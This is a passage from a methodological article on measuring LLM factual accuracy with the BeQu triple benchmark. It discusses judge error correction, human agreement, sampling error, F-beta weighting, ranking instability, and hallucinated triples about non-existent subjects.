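The 2.2% supports Giordano and Razniewski's conclusion that the judge almost never accepts false triples, but only for triples with swapped objects. These are easier to reject than many real errors because a random town or a stranger's birth date rarely resembles anything in the passages. Models tend to make more plausible mistakes, such as giving the footballer Jerome Messam's birth date as February 1984 instead of April 1985, and the judge could still accept many of these.

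An evaluator can test for this with controls of increasing difficulty. Changing Lindqvist's birth year from 1933 to 1833 gives an easy control, and changing it to 1932 gives a harder one. Changing her birthplace to Valparaíso is also an easy control, while changing it to a village just outside Uppsala is a hard one. Reporting the share of triples accepted at each level would show the difficulty at which the judge starts to fail.

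*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole answers. Its program paraphrases a correct answer and then adds errors in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step moves the adoption of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August, the second changes the year to 1781, and the last changes the colonies' former ruler to Spain. A sound measure should give each version a lower score than the one before. To check the program, two evaluators compared its altered answers with an expert's versions, without knowing which was which. They rated 85% of 100 pairs as ties.

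In tests by Gharsallah and colleagues, a measure that splits answers into claims and compares them with the correct answer tracked the damage to answers better than a judge that rated the whole answer at once. This supports checking claims separately, although the measure was given the correct answer and did not have to search for it. Gharsallah and colleagues also describe two earlier tests, FBI and BUMP, that give reasons for caution. In FBI, language-model judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of deliberately damaged answers. BUMP uses only errors written by people, because its creators had found that machine-made errors differ systematically from human ones. Artificial errors may also differ from those a tested model makes unprompted, so the best negative controls are probably false triples that people have found in real output.

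### Correcting a score with the controls

The controls also provide a way to estimate what precision would be if the procedure made no mistakes. Let p be the true share of generated triples that the corpus supports. Let s be the share of supported triples that the procedure accepts, and f the share of unsupported triples that it accepts. The accepted triples come from both groups:

observed precision = s × p + f × (1 − p)

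Suppose that a model generates 1,000 triples and the corpus supports 900. With BeQu's values, s = 0.915 and f = 0.022, the procedure accepts about 824 of the supported triples and 2 of the others, for an observed precision of 0.826 instead of 0.900. Solving the equation for p reverses the calculation:

p = (observed precision − f) ÷ (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula requires s to be greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise the judge does no better than guessing.

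GPT-5.4 has an observed precision of 84.4% in BeQu. The formula gives (0.844 − 0.022) ÷ 0.893, or 92.0%. This estimates the share of its triples that the corpus supports, not the share that are true.

Applying the same formula to GPT-5 Nano's observed precision of 92.8% gives 101.5%, which is impossible. If the procedure accepts only 91.5% of supported triples, even a perfect model should not score much above 91.5%. Chance might explain part of this small excess, but the judge's labels are stronger evidence that the 91.5% acceptance rate is too low for Nano. The judge labelled 3.1% of Nano's triples contradictory. If those labels are right, at most 96.9% of its triples have support, and its observed precision should be no higher than about 88.7%. For the observed precision to reach 92.8%, the procedure must have accepted at least 95.7% of Nano's supported triples.

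The likely reason is that Nano's triples are easier to confirm than the controls. Its very short lists are probably mostly basic facts that many passages repeat. A model that writes 40 triples per subject will include more obscure facts, which the search misses more often. For such a model, s could be below 0.915, and f could be above 0.022 if its errors are plausible.

These differences can change the estimate more than the correction does. Gemini 3 Flash, which writes about 45 triples per subject, has an observed precision of 64.0%. Correcting this with BeQu's control values gives 69.2%. If s were 0.80 and f stayed the same, the result would be 79.4%. It would be 64.1% with an s of 0.915 and an f of 0.15. These alternative values are invented, but the existing controls cannot rule them out.

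For recall, f matters most, because most reference triples are not covered and a lenient judge has many chances to accept one wrongly. Giordano and Razniewski report no negative control for recall. If f were 0.05 and s were the 0.929 from their test with complete lists, GPT-5.4's recall would fall from 26.4% to 24.3%, but GPT-5 Nano's would fall by half, from 8.9% to 4.4%. Running reference triples with swapped objects against each model's list would show whether f is high enough to matter.

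#### Comparing two models

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the 1978 formula because it still works when the controls and the test contain different proportions of correct items. For example, BeQu's controls are all supported or nearly all unsupported, while a model's output is a mixture. But the formula assumes that s and f are the same in the controls and the test, and this assumption fails for GPT-5 Nano.

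Correcting every model's precision with the same s and f cannot change how the models rank. The formula divides the difference between any two models by s − f, which makes every gap in BeQu about 12% wider. If the judge treats two models differently and puts them in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and widens the gap between them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with s − f at only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting the labels with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that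 excluded zero. BeQu's s − f of 0.893 is far better, but it comes from easy controls rather than from the tested models' own triples.

A safer correction uses human labels for a sample of each model's output. Suppose people find support for 90 of 100 triples from GPT-5.4, while the judge accepts 86 of the same 100. The judge's score is 4 points too low, so the evaluator adds 4 points to the score for all 1,000 triples, raising it from 84.4% to 88.4%. Fiedler tested a refined version, PPI++, which gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. It put Gemma ahead in biology, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. However, every new model needs new labels, so testing 20 models with 100 triples each would require people to label 2,000 triples.

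With that many human labels, the evaluator might not need the judge. A formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives the accuracy a judge needs to be worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect items must be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected score can be more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of answer quality.

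### Agreement with people

Controls have labels that follow from how the evaluator made them. For a model's own triples, someone has to read the evidence. In BeQu's human check, people and the judge gave the same label to 84 of 100 triples for precision and 75 of 100 for recall. The margin of error for a share a in a random sample of n triples is

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

The margin of error is about 7 points either way for precision and 8 for recall. The true agreement on precision could be anywhere from 77% to 91%, so the 9-point gap between the two directions could be due to chance.

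How good 84% agreement is depends on how often a judge would match people by always giving the most common label. Across the 20 models, the judge labelled 64% of generated triples entailed and 75% of reference triples neutral. If the human check had a similar mix, a judge that always answered "neutral" in the recall check would have agreed with people about as often as the actual judge did. Publishing a table of human labels against the judge's labels would settle this by showing how often the judge agreed when people labelled a triple entailed.

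People also disagree with one another. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims from *FActScore* and agreed on 73.0%. GPT-5 Nano, as the judge, agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%, which is about as much as can be expected of a judge on such claims. But if the students had agreed on 95%, as the annotators for RefChecker did, 77% would point to a serious weakness in the judge.

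#### Why agreement is not enough

The agreement rate alone does not determine the error in the average, even if the rate is known exactly. Suppose that the judge and a person disagree on 16 of 100 triples. If the judge wrongly accepts 8 and wrongly rejects 8, the measured precision is correct. If it wrongly accepts all 16, the measured precision is 16 points too high. If all the disagreements are between neutral and contradictory, they do not affect precision.

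Errors sometimes go mostly in one direction. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked whether cited sources fully supported the claims in long answers. They agreed with a language-model judge on 69% of claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. The judge therefore rated about 22 percentage points more of the claims as supported than the researchers did (31% × 0.85 − 31% × 0.15). Agreement rose to 75% when they left out one system, whose claims were often unclear, so the judge's reliability also varied with the system it was judging.

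Such variation can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the corpus supports 80% of model A's triples and 75% of model B's, and the judge classifies 90% of each model's triples correctly. If all its mistakes are rejecting supported triples from A and accepting unsupported triples from B, A scores 70% and B scores 85%. Detecting this requires people to check the judge's decisions for each model. BeQu's 100 triples, spread evenly over 20 models, would provide only five per model.

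### Sampling error

For BeQu's samples of 1,000 triples, the same formula gives a margin of 2.2 points for GPT-5.4's precision of 84.4% and 2.7 points for its recall of 26.4%. A difference of one or two points between models that were each run once is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Over five runs, GPT-5.4's precision had a standard deviation of 0.6 points and its recall 0.9 points. All the runs used the same 500 subjects, so these figures reflect variation in the model's output and in the sample of triples, but not the variation that would come from choosing different subjects.

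The choice of subjects adds error because triples about the same subject tend to get the same label. If the model confuses Lindqvist with someone else, most of its triples about her will be wrong. If her corpus is small, many will be neutral. With 1,000 triples drawn at random from 500 subjects, the margin of error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between the labels of two triples about the same subject. If r is 0.3, GPT-5.4's margin for precision rises from 2.2 to 2.8 points.

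An evaluator can avoid guessing r by resampling whole subjects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs with known answers. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and pooled all the pairs from those papers. They also redrew the judge's error rates to reflect the limited number of known answers, then applied the 1978 correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. For BeQu, an evaluator would draw subjects instead of papers.

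A corrected score also inherits the sampling error of the controls. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula that, without its small adjustments for small samples, amounts to

margin = 1.96 × √(o(1 − o) ÷ n + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀) ÷ (s − f)

Here o is the observed precision, n is the number of generated triples, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of positive and negative controls. GPT-5.4's corrected precision of 92.0% has a margin of 2.6 points. With only 100 controls of each kind, the margin would be 6.2 points. Neither margin accounts for the larger risk that the error rates on the controls do not apply to GPT-5.4's triples.

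### Scores compared with human judgement

Another way to validate a measure is to score many answers, have people rate the same answers, and calculate the correlation between the scores and the ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion to the ratings, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are too high or too low overall, so a checker that always found half as many hallucinations as people did would still have a perfect correlation.

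Hu, Ru and colleagues tested RefChecker on the same 2,100 answers they had used to compare claim sizes. They compared the share of claims it labelled neutral or contradictory with the share human annotators had found, and did the same for three earlier methods. Two of these, FActScore and FacTool, check claims against a reference. The third, SelfCheckGPT, asks the model the same question several times and looks for inconsistencies between the answers.

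| Method | Answers from memory | Answers from retrieved documents | Answers from a relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, with Claude 2 and GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RefChecker, with open models | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| FacTool | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| FActScore | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

RefChecker did best when models answered from memory, which is also how BeQu tests them. This may be partly because these answers contained more errors. Annotators found that 25% of the claims were contradictory, compared with 13% and 6% in the other two settings. When most answers are nearly free of errors, they differ less from one another, and a few wrong labels can hide the differences. The human labels on triples may favour RefChecker here too.

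To test RAGChecker, Ru and colleagues had two annotators compare 280 pairs of answers, each pair from two systems responding to the same question. The annotators said which answer was better and by how much. Ru and colleagues then correlated these preferences with the differences between the paired answers' RAGChecker scores.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
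| RAGAS answer similarity, the strongest alternative | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| One annotator with the other | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

RAGChecker came fairly close to the agreement between annotators, but its correlation was lowest for correctness (0.50), which precision is meant to capture. With 280 pairs, that correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, so RAGChecker's lead over RAGAS on correctness is uncertain. By rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, RAGAS was slightly ahead on completeness (0.61 against 0.58), although Ru and colleagues describe RAGChecker's correlations as the strongest on all three qualities.

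A measure that works on one collection of answers may fail on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied six groups of hallucination measures, from counts of shared words to a GPT-4 judge, with 37 language models and four datasets. Five collections of answers had human labels. Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue, had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.83 on three collections of dialogue similar to its training data, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two collections from another benchmark, about the same as guessing. The GPT-4 judge was the most consistent, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84.

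The measures also correlated weakly with one another. On two collections where most answers were hallucinations, two measures labelled every answer a hallucination, so they often agreed with better measures without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test a triple check against a corpus, so their results do not give its error rate. The results are still a good reason to repeat the validation when the subjects, the corpus or the style of output changes, rather than rely on RefChecker's figures from 2024.

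### What to report

Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know its details. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports an attempt to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual. None of the published results held up in full. Some of the released code differed from its published description, and one method's judge was no longer available and had to be replaced. The paper also found that the evidence source, the target number of facts used for recall, and the judge each affected the scores more than any of the five methods did.

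Giordano and Razniewski make this easier for BeQu by publishing its corpora, 1.98 million generated triples and 387,732 of the judge's labels with explanations. Fiedler gives a checklist for studies that use language-model judges, and several of its points appear below. For another team to reproduce a triple check, a report should state:

- the subjects, how the evaluator chose them, and how many received an empty answer
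- the exact version of the tested model, the date, the prompt and the settings, and the extractor if there was one
- the contents and date of the reference corpus, with a stored copy if the licence allows
- how the program cut the texts into passages, which search method it used, and how many passages the judge received
- the judge's exact version and full prompt, including the rule for conflicting evidence
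- the number of triples with each label, the formula for each score, and whether subjects or triples count equally
- the number of controls of each kind, how the evaluator made them, the results, and whether the published scores are raw or corrected
- a table of human labels against the judge's labels for each model, and how often people agreed with one another
- the margin of error, and whether it covers the choice of subjects, the draw of triples, repeated runs and the controls

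## What the method found in twenty language models

In BeQu's main experiment, Giordano and Razniewski prompted 20 models about the same 500 subjects, five times each. In each run, the judge labelled 1,000 generated and 1,000 reference triples per model. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at the medium setting. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1, although its precision was well below that of the next two models.

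| Model | Rank | Triples per subject | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 45 | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 20 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 13 | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 37 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 18 | 4 | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 16 | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

No model had both high precision and high recall. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 25 more triples per subject than GPT-5.4, but the corpus supported only about 12 of those 25. Across all 20 models, the number of triples had almost no correlation with F1. Qwen 3.5 27B, for example, wrote 60 triples per subject and came 12th.

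Claude Opus 4.6 had low recall on the Donald L. Conner House, a historic building. It wrote only five triples and left out the architect, address and year of construction. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all three, as well as the building's listing on the US National Register of Historic Places.

Models with downloadable weights did fairly well. Kimi K2.5 came fourth, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 came eighth and ninth. Among the ten such models, larger ones usually scored higher. In the paper's 14 October 2026 version, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of model size was 0.85. The main exception, Llama 4 Scout, has 109 billion parameters but ranks below Gemma 3 12B, which has about a ninth as many.

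The corpus most often contradicted basic facts, such as what kind of thing the subject is, where it is, and a person's dates or nationality. One model called the photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart French instead of Belgian, and another called Whitmell P. Martin British instead of American. Errors of this kind may be the most common partly because such facts appear so often in model output. Different models can also get the same fact wrong. Hu and colleagues compared a GPT model with a Llama model on the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, and both gave a birth date that conflicts with Wikipedia.

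Giordano and Razniewski use Welch's t-test to compare each model's F1 with that of the next model down. The test checks whether the gap between two averages is larger than the variation between runs would explain. They put models in the same tier when the test cannot distinguish them. Gemini 3 Flash is clearly first, because its lead of 0.050 over GPT-5.4 is about seven times the standard error. GPT-5.4's lead of 0.012 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to put them in different tiers.

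Two models in the same tier can still differ clearly. In the October version, the second tier ranged from Kimi K2.5 at 0.356 to GPT-5 Mini at 0.292. Adjacent models had similar scores, but the gap between the first and the last was many times larger than the variation between runs.

### How much precision should count

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A more general formula lets the evaluator choose the balance:

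Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1. With β = 0.5, precision has 80% of the weight in the harmonic mean, and with β = 2, recall has 80%. For Gemini 3 Flash, F0.5 is 1.25 × 0.640 × 0.349 ÷ (0.25 × 0.640 + 0.349), or 0.549. Giordano and Razniewski report only F1, but their precision and recall figures are enough to calculate the other two scores:

| Model | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
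|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.549 | 0.452 | 0.384 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.586 | 0.402 | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.588 | 0.390 | 0.292 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.322 | 0.162 | 0.109 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same F0.5, and both score higher than Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash loses the lead once β falls below about 0.64, which is not far from equal weighting. GPT-5 Nano has the highest precision of the four, but it would lead only with a β below about 0.08, which gives recall almost no weight.

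F0.5 suits uses where nobody will check the output, such as filling a database automatically or publishing short biographies without an editor. F2 suits a first draft that someone will check line by line, because deleting a wrong claim is easier than noticing a missing one. F1 is a reasonable default for a general ranking, but the two kinds of failure rarely matter exactly equally in practice.

It can be easier to choose a cost than a value of β. Suppose each supported triple is worth 1 point and each unsupported triple costs c points. Multiplying the average list length by precision gives a rough value for each subject:

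- Gemini 3 Flash: 28.6 − 16.1c
- GPT-5.4: 16.9 − 3.1c
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11.5 − 1.5c

Gemini 3 Flash is the best of the three if c is below 0.9, GPT-5.4 is best from there to about 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is best above that. At c = 1, where an unsupported triple does as much harm as a supported one does good, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of the model that leads by F1. This calculation treats every unsupported triple as equally harmful, though some are true facts missing from the corpus.

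Tests with fixed questions involve the same choice. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reruns a Google test that allows models to decline a question, and scores each model by the share of all questions it answers correctly. Google's score is the harmonic mean of that share and the share correct among the questions the model attempted. Suppose one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another attempts 60 and gets 54 right. The first scores higher on Epoch AI's measure, 0.60 to 0.54, but the second scores higher on Google's, 0.68 to 0.60.

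### The leader changed from version to version

The ranking also depends on how the evaluator carries out the check. Giordano and Razniewski have revised BeQu several times since May 2026, and three versions of their paper put three different models first:

| Model | Rank in May | Rank on 14 October | Rank in the latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
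| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The May ranking came from a smaller test, with 200 subjects, 500 sampled triples in each direction and Llama 4 Scout as the judge. By October, Giordano and Razniewski had changed the judge, enlarged the sample and prompted the models again, so it is hard to attribute the differences to any one change.

The later change is easier to interpret. The recall figures in the October version and the latest one are identical, which implies that the models' lists of triples stayed the same. Only the precision labels changed:

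| | Entailed | Neutral | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, October | 39.3% | 56.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, latest | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4, October | 67.1% | 28.2% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4, latest | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

The results most likely changed because the judge received more relevant passages in the latest version, which allowed it to confirm some neutral triples and contradict others. A more lenient judge would also have moved triples from neutral to entailed, but it would probably not have found twice as many contradictions in Gemini 3 Flash's output. Gemini 3 Flash had the most room to improve because more than half of its triples had been neutral, and it rose from third place to first with the same set of triples.

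Anyone comparing a new model with BeQu's ranking should therefore use the same version of the whole procedure. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 differs by 0.08 between versions, which is more than its lead over GPT-5.4.

### More reasoning, longer lists and fixed vocabularies

In further experiments, Giordano and Razniewski kept the model the same and changed its settings or its prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 responded strongly to the amount of reasoning:

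| Reasoning setting | Triples per subject | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 85.3% | 17.2% | 0.286 |
| Medium | 19 | 79.7% | 24.7% | 0.377 |
| High | 23 | 76.9% | 30.6% | 0.438 |

At the low setting, Opus produced a reasoning trace for only 60 of the 500 subjects. At the high setting, it returned fewer empty lists, and its other lists were longer. Precision fell because the corpus supported roughly 70% of the added triples, compared with 85% of the triples at the low setting.

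The gain in recall outweighed the loss in precision, even for a user who cares mostly about precision, since F0.5 rose from 0.476 to 0.590. With high reasoning, Opus also had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at any setting. It therefore placed fifth in the main ranking partly because every model was tested at medium reasoning.

More reasoning did not help the other two models in the same way. GPT-5.4's F1 ranged from 0.378 to 0.403 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.374 to 0.404. Both did best at the medium setting. Each setting was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

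#### Asking for more triples

Models produced more triples when the prompt suggested more, but the increase was less than proportional. The smallest version of the prompt suggested 5 to 10 triples for popular subjects, and the largest suggested 100 to 200. This twentyfold increase raised the average number of triples per subject from 11 to 26 for GPT-5.4, from 4 to 7 for Llama 4 Scout, and from 11 to 56 for DeepSeek V3.2. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that a prompt can shift a model's balance between precision and recall only to a limited extent.

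DeepSeek did respond: the largest request lowered its precision and raised its recall, so the better prompt depends on how the two are weighted. The largest request scored higher than the smallest on F1 (0.35 to 0.31) but lower on F0.5 (0.42 to 0.46), which gives precision more weight.

#### Restricting the relations

A fixed vocabulary changed the output much more. When the prompt required GPT-5.4 to choose from a list of Schema.org relations, it wrote 8 triples per subject instead of 25 and used 41 different relations across all subjects instead of 3,347. Recall was 11.7%, compared with 20.7% to 27.4% under the open prompts that suggested different numbers of facts.

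Precision rose as recall fell. In the October version, whose precision figures are lower throughout, the Schema.org list gave each of the three tested models its highest precision: 77.3% for GPT-5.4, 67.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 57.9% for Llama 4 Scout. Most of the loss in recall came from the list of permitted relations rather than from the general instruction to follow a schema. When the prompt named Schema.org but gave no list, GPT-5.4 wrote 22 triples per subject, almost as many as with the open prompt.

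GPT-5.4 used a relation from the permitted list in 98% to 99% of its triples. DeepSeek did so in only 59% of its triples with Schema.org and 78% with Wikidata. A developer loading DeepSeek's triples into a database with fixed fields would have to discard or convert many of them.

With LMCRAWL, which asks for relations first and objects afterwards, Llama 4 Scout wrote 74 triples per subject, compared with 6 under the usual prompt. Its F1 in the October version rose from 0.112 to 0.191. Some of that output was runaway repetition or listing. One subject accounted for 6,419 triples, and DeepSeek's longest list had 9,247.

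### Events, people and fame

Giordano and Razniewski also tested three models on 100 subjects from each of ten categories. Events were the easiest for all three and people the hardest:

| Category | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 85.7% | 39.6% | 66.4% | 37.1% |
| Scientific concepts | 84.3% | 29.1% | 59.8% | 35.7% |
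| Works of art | 89.3% | 27.7% | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| Locations | 81.6% | 20.7% | 50.5% | 19.2% |
| People | 81.6% | 13.5% | 35.3% | 12.6% |

GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 in seven categories. DeepSeek was ahead on scientific concepts, animals and plants, where it covered more of the reference.

Giordano and Razniewski interpret GPT-5.4's 32 empty lists for people as deliberate abstention, but the other models' results make this less certain. Llama 4 Scout's F1 also fell from 0.172 on events to 0.042 on people, and nearly two thirds of DeepSeek's triples about people had no support. The people in this sample, most of them minor figures, seem hard for models in general. GPT-5.4 may have returned empty lists partly because it had little information about them, in which case the lists spared users many errors.

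A separate test grouped subjects by their number of Wikidata statements, a rough measure of fame. It used Llama 4 Scout as the judge, so only the trends are comparable with the main results. GPT-5.4's recall was 34% for both obscure and moderately known subjects and 47% for the best-known 5%. Its precision fell as fame rose, from 69% to 64% to 62%. DeepSeek's precision rose with fame from 37% to 48%, and its recall rose from 35% to 47%.

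The fall in GPT-5.4's precision is surprising, since the ChatGPT of 2023 was far more accurate about famous people than about obscure ones. The prompt may be the reason, because it suggests giving many more facts for popular subjects, so a model has to go further beyond the facts it can state reliably.

### Subjects that do not exist

BeQu's 100 non-existent subjects include plausible names, such as the Gulf of Varennes and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, and absurd ones, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System. None of the three tested models returned an empty list every time:

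| Model | Non-existent subjects with triples | Triples written | Triples per such subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 | 7 |

Whether DeepSeek or Llama did worse depends on the use. Llama is twice as likely to give an invented answer to a question about one non-existent thing, but DeepSeek produces three times as many invented triples when someone collects them in bulk. A few very long lists may account for much of DeepSeek's total.

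Precision on real subjects doesn't reveal this behaviour. DeepSeek and Llama had similar precision when the prompt suggested the most facts, but Llama wrote triples for about twice as many of the non-existent subjects. Every real subject in BeQu has a Wikipedia article, so there is always something true to write. Precision also ignores empty lists, so a model gets no credit for returning one, even though that is the correct response for a non-existent subject.

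The result for the Gulf of Varennes is also easier to interpret than a neutral label, because the evaluator only counts triples and uses no corpus, search or judge that could cause a mistake.

However, the count does not reflect what the triples contain. If a model wrote (Milan Flying Public Transport System, instanceOf, fictional transport system), the triple would count as an invention even though it is sensible. Some fictional subjects, such as the iPhone 19 Pro, may also become real. Briefly reading the triples would solve the first problem, and an evaluator could replace outdated names.

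Precision would be lower if some subjects did not exist. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote triples for about 90% of the real subjects and DeepSeek for about 98%. If half of a user's subjects did not exist, and each subject a model answered counted equally, GPT-5.4's precision would fall from 84% to about 68% and DeepSeek's from 55% to about 38%.

Llama 4 Scout seems to have answered more readily about fictional subjects than about real ones. Its triples in the main experiment covered only about 341 of the 500 real subjects, so it apparently produced none for around a third of them, but it produced none for only 9 of the 100 fictional subjects. The names may explain this, since anyone can guess that the Valdora Strait is a strait and that the International Airport of Andorra is in Andorra, whereas the name of an obscure person offers few clues. Models can make the same guesses about real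 subjects, and those guesses will often match the corpus. Some of the precision and recall in the main ranking may therefore come from guessing rather than knowledge.

Invented subjects are especially troublesome when a model builds a whole knowledge base. Hu and colleagues start from one subject, then prompt the model about each name that appears in its triples. If the model invents a prize for Lindqvist, the prize becomes a new subject. A model that behaves like DeepSeek might then write dozens of triples about the prize and introduce more invented names, which are prompted in turn.

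In the May version, which had only ten non-existent subjects, Giordano and Razniewski reported that GPT-5.4 was the only model to write nothing about any of them. With a sample this small, a model that invents triples for 22% of such subjects would still have about an 8% chance of abstaining on all ten.

### What a model writes and what it knows

Low recall under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, because the model may list only some of the facts it can produce. Opus's recall rose with more reasoning, and Llama 4 Scout did much better when LMCRAWL prompted it for one relation at a time.

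An evaluator could better estimate a model's knowledge by combining the lists it produces under several prompts and reasoning settings before measuring recall. The evaluator would need to consider precision separately, because the combined list would also include the errors from every prompt.

BeQu's request for triples also differs from an ordinary conversation, where a user usually wants one fact or a short explanation. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may make different mistakes from a model that lists facts from memory. The 84.4% for GPT-5.4 is therefore not an estimate of how often its everyday answers are right.

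The ranking is already somewhat old, because developers have released newer models since the tests. Giordano and Razniewski tried out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B and MiniMax M3 as judges, and all three are newer than the ranked models from the same families. The researchers plan to add new models to a leaderboard on the benchmark's website.

Newer models do not necessarily score higher. In an additional test of OpenAI's models, with Llama 4 Scout as the judge, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.453, while its successor, GPT-5.2, had an F1 of 0.284. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of any model in that test, 86%, but its recall was 17%. F1 then rose again with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Most of these swings came from recall, so they may reflect how much each model tended to write as well as its factual knowledge.
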